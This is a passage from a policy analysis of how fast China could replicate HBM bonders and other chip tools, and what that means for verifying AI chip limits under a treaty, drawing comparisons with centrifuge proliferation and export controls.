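A country that has the right machines may still be unable to make much HBM. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI finds that HBM is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000 will use LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory.

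Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. CXMT has reportedly started risk production of HBM3E, a fairly recent generation, and could mass-produce it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

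In Epoch AI's model, equipment turns into output slowly. The model uses estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, and accounts for memory that fails during production. On these assumptions, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers. The ratio falls to 11 by 2028, partly because CXMT and XMC have more capacity and partly because they waste less of it. Even then, Chinese HBM would support only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

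This shortage could come from too few memory wafers or from poor yields at any of a dozen steps, so it doesn't show that China lacks working bonders. Even if output grew, CXMT might be using imported bonders, so inspectors would need to look at the machines on its line to tell whether China has copied one.

Even this limited supply is large compared with what a treaty violator might need. The Ascend 950DT, the Huawei chip that will use Chinese HBM, has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2,000 of them. That is less than 1% of the 240,000 in Epoch AI's estimate.

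Huawei's LPDDR chips are a bigger problem for bonder records, since half of the company's 2026 production needs no HBM bonder. Huawei designed these chips for processing prompts, when memory speed matters less. They contain the same processor dies as the HBM version but have well under half its memory bandwidth. It isn't clear how well they would train a frontier model. If they could train one tolerably well, a secret factory could avoid the HBM chokepoint today without copying anything.

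### Lithography machines

Lithography is the best-documented case and the slowest. SMEE took nine years from its founding to build its 90-nanometer prototype, and 15 years later it still hasn't sold the machine commercially.

The newer immersion machines are further along. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) says that China's program has moved beyond prototypes and towards limited commercial deployment. The first units were due in 2026 at the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. The article treats the news as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, which had forecast barely a month earlier that commercial-scale machines would arrive in the mid-2030s.

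The forecast could still be right, because it was about commercial scale. But a treaty designer who had read "mid-2030s" as the date of the first usable machine would have been unprepared.

The immersion machine's development time depends almost entirely on the start date. It is a little under three years from Aishengna's registration, 11 years from the Made in China 2025 plan, and 24 years from the founding of SMEE, whose teams Aishengna absorbed. None of these figures covers the full time needed to copy the tool, because chipmakers still had to validate the machines.

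The EUV machine is harder still to copy. According to TrendForce, the prototype that Reuters revealed in December 2025 was complete by early that year, and former ASML engineers worked on it. Ground News' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, a summary of the same investigation, describes a six-year push, which puts the start around 2019. It also reports that about 100 recent graduates reverse-engineered parts and that the machine uses components from Nikon, Canon and old ASML systems. So China needed five or six years, a lot of foreign hardware and the help of former ASML engineers to build a prototype that generates EUV light.

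The government's target of working chips by 2028 would bring the total to nine years, and the 2030 date that insiders find more realistic would make it 11. A machine that meets either date may still not be reliable enough for factory use. CNAS gives 2030 as the earliest date for commercial viability and warns that Beijing has often overstated its breakthroughs in chip equipment. Epoch AI doesn't expect domestic EUV machines before 2030 either. One analyst puts China at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. ASML's machines took another 15 years to reach commercial production, and at the same pace China's would reach it in about 2040.

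News from October 2026 fits the slower estimates. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Mass production of this one component would then begin between 2029 and 2031, and engineers would still have to combine it with the optics and the rest of the machine. Jo (2026) was similarly cautious that month in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

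### Gas centrifuges

There are few completed cases of copying chip tools, so the gas centrifuge, a controlled technology that many states have copied, is a useful comparison. It separates the isotopes of uranium by spinning it at high speed. The enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, with more enrichment, a bomb. Governments have tried to restrict the technology since about 1960.

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014, *International Security*) uses the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries to examine whether such restrictions can work. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 programs and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations. This is far better than the evidence on Chinese bonders, where most of the information comes from companies and anonymous insiders.

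Kemp's chapter in *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Sokolski, reports that groups of 10 to 20 engineers built prototype centrifuges in one to two years. Of the 20 countries that succeeded, 17 began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do little to control, and 14 developed a centrifuge good enough for weapons without foreign help. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the last figure at 13.

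The one-to-two-year figure is for a prototype, though, and a weapons program needs many machines that run reliably. Kemp's chapter gives only a rough time for success, reporting that nine countries had successful programs within a decade of the US attempt to classify centrifuge designs. Several of them began in the early 1960s, including Israel and France in about 1960 and China in 1961. Copying a usable centrifuge therefore probably took more than two years and, for these countries, no more than about ten.

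Foreign help mattered less than is often assumed. The United States did benefit. In 1958 it hired Gernot Zippe, who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner, to reproduce the machine, and by 1960 it had published his reports, which many later programs used as a starting point. But Kemp thinks only South Africa and Iraq received direct assistance that was both technically sound and early enough to speed up their programs. Pakistan's stolen plans were for an advanced machine that was very hard to make, and they probably delayed its program.

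Kemp concludes that supply controls can no longer stop a state from building basic centrifuges. The technology was a barrier until ordinary manufacturing improved during the 1970s and 1980s. The remaining obstacle is running a research program, which seems to have defeated Libya and possibly Iraq. Kemp would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons. He doesn't want to abolish the controls, which still limit the spread of higher-performance centrifuges, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, adds that controls make the work harder by forcing states to solve problems themselves.

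### Testing the three-to-seven-year range

The table puts the cases together. "Years taken" runs to the milestone in the same row, which in most cases comes before line acceptance.

| Case | Start | Milestone reached | Years taken | Outside help | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura hybrid bonder | Unclear; before mid-2026 | Application at a customer, 2026 | Unknown | Unclear | Company report, through the trade press |
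| Chinese etching and deposition tools | Unclear | About a tenth of some world markets, 2024 | Unknown | Unclear | Good on sales, poor on start dates |
| SMEE 90-nanometer lithography machine | 2002 | Prototype, 2011 | 9; no commercial sales after 24 | Unclear | Fair; the start is the company's founding |
| Aishengna immersion lithography machine | 2023, or 2002 counting SMEE | First five delivered for validation, 2026 | 3, or 24 | Teams from SMEE | Corporate records and press reports |
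| Chinese EUV machine | About 2019 | Prototype producing light, early 2025 | 5 to 6 | Former ASML engineers; salvaged foreign parts | Anonymous insiders; start date second-hand |
| Chinese EUV machine, working chips | About 2019 | Not reached; target 2028, more likely 2030 | 9 to 11 if met | As above | A target, not a result |
| US copy of the Soviet centrifuge | 1958 | Published reports, by 1960 | About 2 | An engineer from the Soviet program | Scholarly history |
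| Basic centrifuges in other programs | Mostly 1960 to 1979 | Prototype | 1 to 2 | None for 14 of 20 successful countries | Scholarly history with interviews |

No row has a Chinese tool with both a known start date and a factory's acceptance for production, which is the evidence a treaty designer would most want. The cases therefore can't properly test the range, but they can show where it is plausible.

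EUV machines clearly take longer than seven years to copy. Immersion machines do too, if one counts what SMEE's engineers had learned before they moved to Aishengna. Etching and deposition tools could take more or less than seven years. A centrifuge prototype takes less than three years, and a working program may well take three to seven.

Bonders fit the range under fairly ordinary assumptions. If a Chinese factory accepts Naura's machine at the end of 2027, and serious work on it began between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, replication would have taken three to seven years. Whatever the total, a machine already at a customer might need only another year or two.

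Having more competing firms also shortens the wait, because a verifier has to worry about whichever succeeds first. If one firm has a 10% chance of success within three years, the chance that at least one of three such independent firms succeeds is 27%. Real firms share customers, suppliers and staff, so their chances are not independent and the true figure would be lower. Still, the average time individual companies take will overstate how long the state as a whole needs.

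### How far a centrifuge resembles a bonder

A bonder is harder to copy than a basic centrifuge. The information needed to build a centrifuge has been public for decades, and Kemp writes that basic models require no exotic tools or materials. Bonder makers keep much of their know-how to themselves, and their machines need precise components that a copying state may have to import. A state with poor centrifuges can compensate by building more of them, but a bonder that makes poor joints ruins whole stacks, and the losses grow with the number of layers.

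The bonder also depends on a much larger industry. Kemp thinks nearly any country could build a simple centrifuge, but a bonder is useful only to a state that can obtain advanced memory dies, and very few states make them. This narrows the list of potential violators considerably, but it offers little reassurance about China, which has the most active bonder programs and already has a memory maker, CXMT.

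The two machines are otherwise similar. Both are small enough to develop and run indoors, and neither has to match the best commercial model to be dangerous. Kemp also found that states could build basic centrifuges without access to materials that exporters could control. Suppliers then can't stop the work by refusing sales, and inspectors can't detect it by tracking purchases. The same would be true of a bonder made entirely from Chinese parts.

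Copying a fixed technology also gets easier over time. Kemp, as quoted by Nextgov, explains the spread of centrifuges this way: the technology needed for nuclear weapons stood still while states' own abilities grew. Commercial HBM keeps improving, so Chinese firms may trail Hanmi and SK hynix for many years. But a treaty with a fixed limit on training would give violators a fixed target. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used HBM from Samsung, and Epoch AI believes most of the Samsung stockpile was HBM2E in stacks of eight, two generations behind what CXMT is now attempting. A toolmaker that can't build a competitive bonder in 2030 may well be able to build one for stacking that older memory.

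## Whether withholding a tool speeds its copying

How long a state takes to copy a bonder depends partly on whether it can still buy one, which a treaty would affect. If suppliers refuse to sell, Chinese toolmakers may gain customers they would otherwise struggle to find, and sales records would stop being useful sooner. But the toolmakers may also lose parts and expertise they need. China has experienced both effects since 2022, and they seem to matter at different stages of copying.

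### Customers, money and missing parts

If a foreign government blocks the sale of a proven tool, a chipmaker has to try a domestic one or go without. If it tries one, the domestic toolmaker gets an order, a production line on which to find the machine's faults, and a customer who badly wants them fixed. According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), AMEC and Naura replaced US suppliers at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC in this way and gained production experience faster than they otherwise could have.

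State money adds to the effect. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), and toolmakers are among its priorities. American Affairs also reports that since late 2025 officials have typically rejected plans for new factories if fewer than half the tools would be domestic, though they are more lenient with factories for advanced chips. The rule is unofficial and probably unwritten.

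Withholding a tool can also hinder copying, because engineers can learn a lot by dismantling a foreign machine. Factories need spare parts and skilled service to keep their existing machines running. ASML's immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site in China, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Domestic toolmakers need foreign components too. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen of CSIS, says that until October 2022 foreign firms could generally sell them critical components and expert advice. US rules then cut off much of this help.

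*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that US applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in restricted fields, relative to unrestricted ones. Anyone can read a patent wherever its owner files it, so the drop is better evidence that US firms were losing interest in the Chinese market than that Chinese engineers were learning less.

A lack of components and expertise probably hurts a toolmaker most while it is still building a prototype. Customers who can't buy the tool elsewhere help most afterwards, when the toolmaker needs a factory willing to test its machine. Refusing to sell a tool may therefore slow a program at first but speed it up once it has a prototype. Naura says its bonder is already at a customer, so refusing to sell bonders to China now might well shorten the remaining time to indigenization.

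### The October 2022 controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of equipment for advanced chips to all Chinese factories and barred Americans from helping those factories. Earlier rules had mostly targeted particular companies. Business at foreign toolmakers in China slowed so sharply that one told its staff to relax for a couple of months, according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2022). Industry sources already saw an opening for Chinese rivals.

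Many analysts think the controls backfired. American Affairs calls them "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, CSIS) points out that Beijing had spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results. Once those companies feared losing their foreign supply, they came to share the government's interest in buying Chinese. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich) adds that Chinese chipmakers are replacing US tools with Japanese and European ones as well as domestic ones. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two US toolmakers that would benefit from looser controls, funded that report.

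Chinese insiders agree that the restrictions helped their industry. In November 2026, Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* quoted the head of a trade association as saying that dozens of firms now make key equipment for every step, with no major differences between their products. This duplication wastes investors' money, but it also makes a verifier's job harder, because only one of those firms has to succeed for China to replace a withheld tool.

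Allen replies that China's policy of self-sufficiency predates the export controls. A Chinese government plan called for it in 2006, and a 2015 roadmap set deadlines for particular tools, including domestic immersion lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, on which the United States had placed no export controls. This is good evidence that China would have tried to copy chip tools anyway, but weaker evidence that Chinese chipmakers would have agreed to use the copies.

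The controls also had large gaps. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that US officials licensed sales very loosely in the first year. SMIC ordered equipment for its older factories that only its advanced Shanghai factory could plausibly use. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that China bought most of the immersion lithography machines ASML sold in 2024. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that these purchases were legal, partly because Dutch and Japanese firms could sell to some Chinese buyers that US firms could not. The October 2022 controls are therefore not a clean test of whether withholding tools speeds copying, and withholding can't explain all the growth of Chinese toolmakers since then.

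YMTC is the closest to a real test, because US officials were much stricter with it than with SMIC or CXMT. By Fuller's figures, Chinese firms supplied about 21% of its etching tools and 10% of its deposition tools in 2021. American Affairs reports that YMTC now has an advanced production line with only domestic tools, although other reporting says its advanced products still depend on foreign ones. Either way, YMTC has greatly increased its use of Chinese tools in five years. But the switch was easier for YMTC than it would be for a maker of AI processors, because YMTC makes flash memory, which doesn't need the most advanced lithography.

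In 2019, according to Allen, YMTC and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full-time on replacing US technology. No significant US controls applied to the company then, so the fear of a refusal was enough to prompt the effort. A treaty that allows bonder sales but leaves the buyer worried about next year's supply could therefore combine the drawbacks of withholding and selling, because the buyer would have both a strong motive to copy the tools and plenty of foreign help.

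### Spending, orders and shares before and after

The most quoted comparison of China's domestic share of chip equipment probably exaggerates the gain. Shivakumar and colleagues compare a share of 10% to 15% before the controls with 35% in 2025, but the 35% is a share of machines. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an ETNews article, gives both measures for 2025 and puts the share of spending at only about 23%. If the earlier figure refers to spending, as seems likely, the real gain was about half as large as the comparison suggests.

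| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic share of spending on tools in China | 9.6% or 15% in 2023, depending on the source (Allen) | 23% in 2025 (이) | Different sources |
| Domestic share of deposition tools bought by Chinese foundries | 8.5% in 2020 (Fuller) | 25% in January to October 2022 (Fuller) | Almost all before the October 2022 controls |
| Purchases from five leading foreign toolmakers | About $23 billion in 2022 | $38 billion in 2024 (ARY News) | Includes stockpiling |
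| Research spending by eight Chinese toolmakers | Very fast growth from 2015 (Allen) | Somewhat slower growth after 2021 (Allen) | Omits Huawei's toolmakers |

The domestic share in deposition had already tripled by October 2022, which counts against dating the boom to that month. The rise may still have been a reaction to US policy, because the United States had restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

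Orders are even harder to interpret. Reuters reported that Chinese toolmakers won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of 2023. Fuller checked the investment bank report behind this claim and found that it counted machines regardless of price, covered few factories and left out most of the advanced ones. Sales have grown since. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026. Their margins mostly didn't keep up, which suggests that the industry may have captive customers but individual firms still have to compete for them.

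No one can observe what would have happened in China without the controls. Chen reported that the AI boom and new memory factories have also increased demand, and 이 cites a worldwide tool shortage that pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic tools. Even an accurate estimate of the controls' effect on sales would not show how long it takes to replicate a tool.

Comparing types of tool gives slightly better evidence. Dohmen and Feldgoise (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, found that China's world market share in 2025 rose most in ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, and in deposition tools. China's share of the lithography market, where foreign controls are tightest for the best machines, was still 0.2%. The most likely explanation is that withholding tools speeds up the use of Chinese versions when Chinese firms can almost make them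 already, but does much less when the tools are far beyond those firms' abilities.

Chinese toolmakers lost market share in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools in the same year. Chinese memory makers were still ordering Korean bonders in 2025, so the loss fits the view that chipmakers avoid domestic tools while they have a choice. But HBM production was booming in South Korea, and that alone could have reduced Chinese toolmakers' share even if they sold more.

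### Three supply policies

A treaty could ban sales of bonders, allow unrestricted sales but require suppliers to report each one, or allow sales only to parties that accept on-site monitoring. These policies differ in how much they make a state want to copy the tool, how much they help it do so, and what verifiers can see.

Refusing sales gives a state the strongest reason to copy. It also makes copying harder, but less so for China than for a newcomer, because Chinese factories already own foreign bonders that engineers can study. Refusal helps inspectors in one way, because any new bonder they find must be domestic, smuggled or wrongly declared. But inspectors lose the benefit of suppliers' regular contact with older machines, and buyers who can't order parts openly will use intermediaries. Fuller describes outside vendors, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, that bought spare parts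 for SMIC's advanced factory, and records of such sales don't show the real customer.

**Unrestricted sales with reporting** weaken the commercial reason to copy. Fuller expected Chinese chipmakers to lose interest in most domestic tools if they came to see loose licensing as normal. The strategic reason remains, and the copying state can get all the machines, parts and advice it wants. Verifiers would have a complete list of sales but could not be sure where each machine went afterwards. A violator might not need a copy, since it could move a good foreign bonder to a secret site and report it as scrapped.

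**Monitored sales** would let inspectors check where each bonder is and how much it is used. The supplier's engineers would keep servicing the machine and would notice if it had moved or was wearing out faster than declared production could explain. The American Enterprise Institute wants to stop ASML from servicing its immersion machines in China, which makes sense if the aim is to limit China's output. For a treaty, however, visits by a foreign engineer every six months would be an inexpensive form of inspection. The buyer would still have reason to copy the machine if it doubted that supply would last, and the arrangement would not cover its domestic machines.

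A rough calculation shows why it would be rash to justify monitored sales by the delay they cause. Suppose that a state refused the tool is certain to start a program at signature, and that the program follows the lognormal curve used earlier. Suppose also that monitored sales halve the chance that the state starts a program, but that any program it does start takes 20% less time because its engineers can study a current machine.

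| Years after signature | Chance of a copy if suppliers refuse | Chance of a copy with monitored sales |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 14% |
| 5 | 60% | 41% |

Refusal is slightly safer until about three years and eight months, and monitored sales are safer after that. The inputs are invented, but they favor monitored sales, and a cautious designer who plans for an early copy would still prefer refusal. China has already started its own program, so monitored sales can't halve the chance of one. A better argument for monitored sales is that they would let inspectors see more.

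### Article VI of the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Under Article VI, parties can normally expect approval to buy AI chips, but transfers of equipment require consensus in the Executive Council. The council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would assess whether the receiving state might divert the equipment or leave the treaty.

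The rule is stricter because a state that leaves the agreement keeps its manufacturing capacity. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can go on making them for many more. Scher and colleagues worry especially about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry with the other parties' help, and then withdraws. At one minute per joint and with no failures, a single bonder could stack enough eight-die memory for about 11,000 H100s each year. The state would also need the memory dies and processors, but the bonder costs only about as much as 40 H100s.

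Article VI also differs from US export controls in that its consensus rule covers transfers *within* a party as well as between parties, which matters a great deal for replication time. Read literally, the rule would bar Naura from selling a bonder for AI memory to CXMT unless the United States agreed. Blocking foreign bonders would then not open their market to domestic toolmakers, and a Chinese toolmaker would lose the declared production lines on which it could test its machines. Inspectors at the declared factories could check for domestic bonders that the council had not approved.

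This could slow copying considerably if China accepted it. But accepting it would give Washington a veto over sales between two Chinese companies, in an industry that Beijing has subsidised for two decades. Defining AI equipment is also a problem, because Article VI leaves transfers of non-AI equipment between parties unrestricted, and a hybrid bonder can be used for both AI and non-AI chips. If negotiators dropped the domestic veto and kept the foreign one, the result would look much more like the October 2022 controls.

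### Fuel banks and sealed centrifuges

Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar choice and have tried to make domestic uranium enrichment unnecessary by guaranteeing fuel for power stations. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states whose normal supply fails. No state drew on it in its first five years, and there is little sign that it led any state to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium and buys its fuel abroad, but it had no enrichment program to abandon.

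Iran is the harder case. It kept enriching uranium even though Russia supplies fuel for its power station at Bushehr. Iranian officials have long pointed to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company that Iran invested in during the 1970s but that did not supply it after the 1979 revolution. They may have used this as an excuse, since a state that wants the option of a bomb won't be satisfied with reactor fuel. But the broken arrangement made later promises of supply easier for Iran to dismiss, much as US controls have made American supply promises easier for Chinese chipmakers to dismiss.

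A fuel guarantee is more like a guaranteed supply of chips than a guaranteed supply of bonders. Article VI already offers parties something like this by presuming that they can buy chips. That may satisfy a state that only wants permitted AI services, but not one that wants uncounted chips.

Sealed centrifuge plants are a better precedent for selling bonders. The European enrichment company Urenco and its partners have equipped plants in the United States and France on "black box" terms, under which the supplier's specialists assemble and install the centrifuges and the host runs the plant without access to the design. The arrangement has worked well there, but both hosts are allies of the supplier states and already had nuclear weapons, so they had little reason to break the seals.

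China was a tougher test. Russia began building centrifuge plants there in the 1990s, also without handing over the technology, and by the early 2010s China was enriching uranium on an industrial scale with its own centrifuges. Chinese engineers had worked on centrifuges since the early 1960s, so this isn't evidence that they copied the Russian machines, but it does show that a reliable foreign supply didn't stop them from wanting their own. International inspectors had access to a Russian-supplied plant but not to the plants with Chinese centrifuges, and monitored bonder sales would leave the same gap.

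A bonder would also be harder to seal than a centrifuge, because a memory maker has to adjust temperature, pressure and timing to suit its own dies, and its staff would learn from doing so. The supplier could still seal the alignment system and the software, along with a counter that records how many joints the machine makes. Inspectors could compare that count with the factory's declared output.

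For a state with no memory industry, the stricter approach of Scher and colleagues is probably right. Such a state has little use for a bonder unless it plans to build the rest of the supply chain, and refusing to sell it one is unlikely to provoke a serious copying program. China already has memory factories, foreign bonders and at least one domestic bonder model with a customer, and it would keep all of these if it were refused more bonders. Martijn Rasser told The Cipher Brief that a technologically autonomous China would pose a greater risk of strategic surprise, but that keeping it dependent indefinitely was unrealistic.

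A limited form of monitored supply would fit China better. Suppliers could replace worn-out bonders one for one, with inspectors watching each old machine being destroyed, and keep servicing the rest. If China then withdrew, it would have little more capacity than when it joined. Under Article VI, the council could also cap annual chip production, so negotiators could set the number of replacements to match. The main drawback would be that Chinese engineers see newer machines, which suppliers could limit by replacing old bonders with the same model.

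## Whether exports by the copying state spread the erosion

Once a Chinese firm can build a working HBM bonder, it can also sell one abroad. Hanmi's sales records would then miss bonders in the buyers' countries as well as in China. This would matter less for most buyers, because a bonder is only one of the many machines needed to make HBM and few states have the others. The loss of coverage would be much wider if China exported whole production lines, or sold unreported bonders to states that already make advanced memory.

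### What a buyer still lacks

The owner of a bonder still needs processor dies, memory dies and people who know how to run the process. Ordinary memory chips won't work, because HBM uses dies with vertical connections built in. In the earlier example of a crude bonder, making enough memory for 1,000 H100s used about 112,000 dies. A violator in China could get them from a domestic memory factory, but a state with no such factory would have to import them secretly.

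Skill is another obstacle. American Affairs describes how losses compound across the steps of making HBM, from the vertical connections to the final testing. A toolmaker's engineers would help a buyer set up the bonder, but they couldn't supply experience with the other steps.

The effect of a Chinese bonder therefore depends on which country buys it. In South Korea or Japan, where factories already make advanced memory, an unreported bonder would open nearly the same gap as a domestic copy. Malaysia has a large packaging industry but would need to get the dies elsewhere. In most other countries the machine would be nearly useless by itself, and a government that wanted uncounted computing power would do better to buy finished chips from Huawei.

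China could change this by exporting a complete production line: a memory factory, the tools for thinning and joining the dies, and a few hundred engineers to get it working. That would spread the ability to make AI chips much further than exporting any number of bonders would. But it would take years and cost billions of dollars, so it would be far easier to notice than the export of a machine that fits in a shipping container.

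### How a copy could travel

Selling the finished machine is the fastest route, since a buyer that has the other inputs could use it within months. The buyer could even be a Chinese packaging firm that buys a bonder in China and ships it to its own plant abroad. Tongfu and Huatian control factories in Malaysia, and JCET has factories in Singapore and South Korea.

The first foreign owner of a Chinese bonder might also resell it to someone the toolmaker doesn't know. Domestic copies free up foreign machines too. If Chinese memory makers switch to Naura's bonders, they will have used Korean ones to dispose of, and Hanmi's records will still list those at their original address.

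Designs and engineers spread the ability to build bonders, which is worse in the long run but slower. If this kind of help halved all the times on the lognormal curve used earlier, the median would fall from 4.6 years to 2.3, and the 10th percentile from 3 years to 1.5. That may overstate the effect, since Kemp found that foreign help sped up very few centrifuge programs. Still, Chinese industry insiders expect a shake-out among toolmakers, which could put many experienced engineers and the failed firms' designs on the market.

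Sales of components are harder to watch. A state building its own bonder needs parts that hold a die still, heat it evenly and align it very precisely. Chinese suppliers that learn to make these parts for Naura can sell them to others, so the next copying state would not have to buy from the foreign suppliers who might have noticed its program. Many of the parts, such as motors and cameras, have thousands of ordinary uses, so inspectors could track only the few most specialised ones.

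Chinese firms could weaken the check legally and openly by selling cheaper machines. If they won half the bonder market outside China, the existing suppliers' sales records would omit half of the new bonders there. This is a realistic prospect, because Chinese firms already dominate the equipment for making solar cells. A supplier that lost enough orders might leave the business, and its engineers would stop visiting the machines it had sold. The check would weaken even in states with no wish to cheat, and their honest purchases would make a dishonest one harder to spot.

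### What China sells abroad today

Data on China's chip-equipment exports are poor. American Affairs reports that Chinese toolmakers are competing formidably in global markets, but it does not support that judgment with an export total. World market share is not a reliable measure of exports, because China itself buys about 40% of the world's chip equipment. Chinese firms had 11% of the world market for dry etching tools in 2024. If China also buys about 40% of those tools, its firms could have reached 11% by winning just over a quarter of their home market, without exporting any tools.

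Customs data don't settle the matter either. The customs category that includes bonders also includes machines for making photomasks and for handling wafers. The broader heading that contains this category also covers equipment for solar cells and flat screens, which China exports in large quantities. The size of an export total therefore doesn't show whether it includes bonders or other advanced chip tools, or how many.

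Most of the advanced tools known to have been sold are for processing wafers. For example, AMEC has supplied etching tools to TSMC, and ACM Research, which does most of its manufacturing in Shanghai, has sold cleaning tools to SK hynix. These customers are among the largest and most closely watched companies in the industry. There seems to be no public report of a Chinese HBM bonder being sold to a foreign buyer, which is unsurprising because Naura's machine only recently reached its first known customer. Chinese firms also lost world market share in packaging tools in 2025, so their exports of these tools are probably still small.

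These exports may not stay small, because a crowded home market with thin margins gives Chinese toolmakers a good reason to look for customers abroad. Meanwhile, the industry is becoming harder to study. In 2024 China's semiconductor industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners, according to American Affairs. The commerce ministry has also put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities because of the firm's reporting on Huawei's chips. TechInsights, which produced the market report behind Hanmi's 71.2% share, is one of the few firms that count bonder sales.

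### The Khan network

The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran the best-documented network for selling a copied technology. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco and took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan. From about 1987, he and a group of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

The network used most of the routes described above. It sold designs, second-hand machines, new components and advice. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa made parts, and a trading company in Dubai arranged shipments. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program.

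States that bought the technology did not get it working quickly. Iran received its first designs in 1987 but did not run its first substantial group of linked centrifuges until 2006. Libya ordered what amounted to a complete enrichment plant but had nothing close to one after six years. It never received most of the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the centrifuges, and it lacked engineers who could make them. North Korea was more successful. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

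Several things made the spread likely. Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuges with a better model, so it had old ones to spare. Khan's laboratory had little outside supervision, though how much Pakistan's leaders knew remains disputed. Pakistan belonged to neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it had no duty to report exports to anyone. The customers couldn't buy openly and would pay well.

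A Chinese toolmaker has less reason to sell secretly, because its legal market is enormous, a secret sale would earn it little by comparison, and the state watches it closely. A small firm about to go bankrupt might be more tempted. The technology is also less useful to an isolated buyer. Libya needed only uranium to feed its centrifuges, and already had some, whereas a buyer of bonders would need a continuing supply of advanced dies.

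The papers Libya surrendered included a nuclear warhead design with some of the text in Chinese. China had apparently given the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, and the network passed it on. Chinese technology has therefore already reached a state China had not chosen to help, which gives China a selfish reason to want conditions on resale.

### China's move into the nuclear supplier group

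China itself once controlled its exports loosely. As late as 1995, a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. Nine years later, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. It applied the same year to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles, but is still not a member.

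The nuclear case went well because China had more to gain from membership than from sales. China wanted foreign reactors and a cooperation agreement with the United States, which Washington had held up since 1985 over Chinese exports. The agreement took effect in 1998, after Beijing promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. The business China gave up was small compared with the reactor program it was planning.

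Chinese state firms earned money from missile sales, and the United States had repeatedly imposed sanctions over those sales. Some members of the missile group doubted that Beijing would enforce the rules, and because the group admits members by consensus, their doubts kept China out. China had already published a missile export list in 2002, closely modelled on the group's. It therefore has formal controls, but it doesn't take part when the members share information about suspicious buyers.

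After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, China agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, although the group's rules generally forbid such sales to states without full inspections. China argued that an earlier agreement covered the new reactors, and several members disagreed. A treaty on chip equipment could avoid a similar dispute by requiring exporting states to list their unfinished contracts when they sign.

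This history suggests that China would accept limits on bonder exports if it got something valuable in return and the lost sales were small. Both conditions are easier to meet now than they would be after Chinese firms had built a large foreign business.

### China's proposal to control 23 AI technologies

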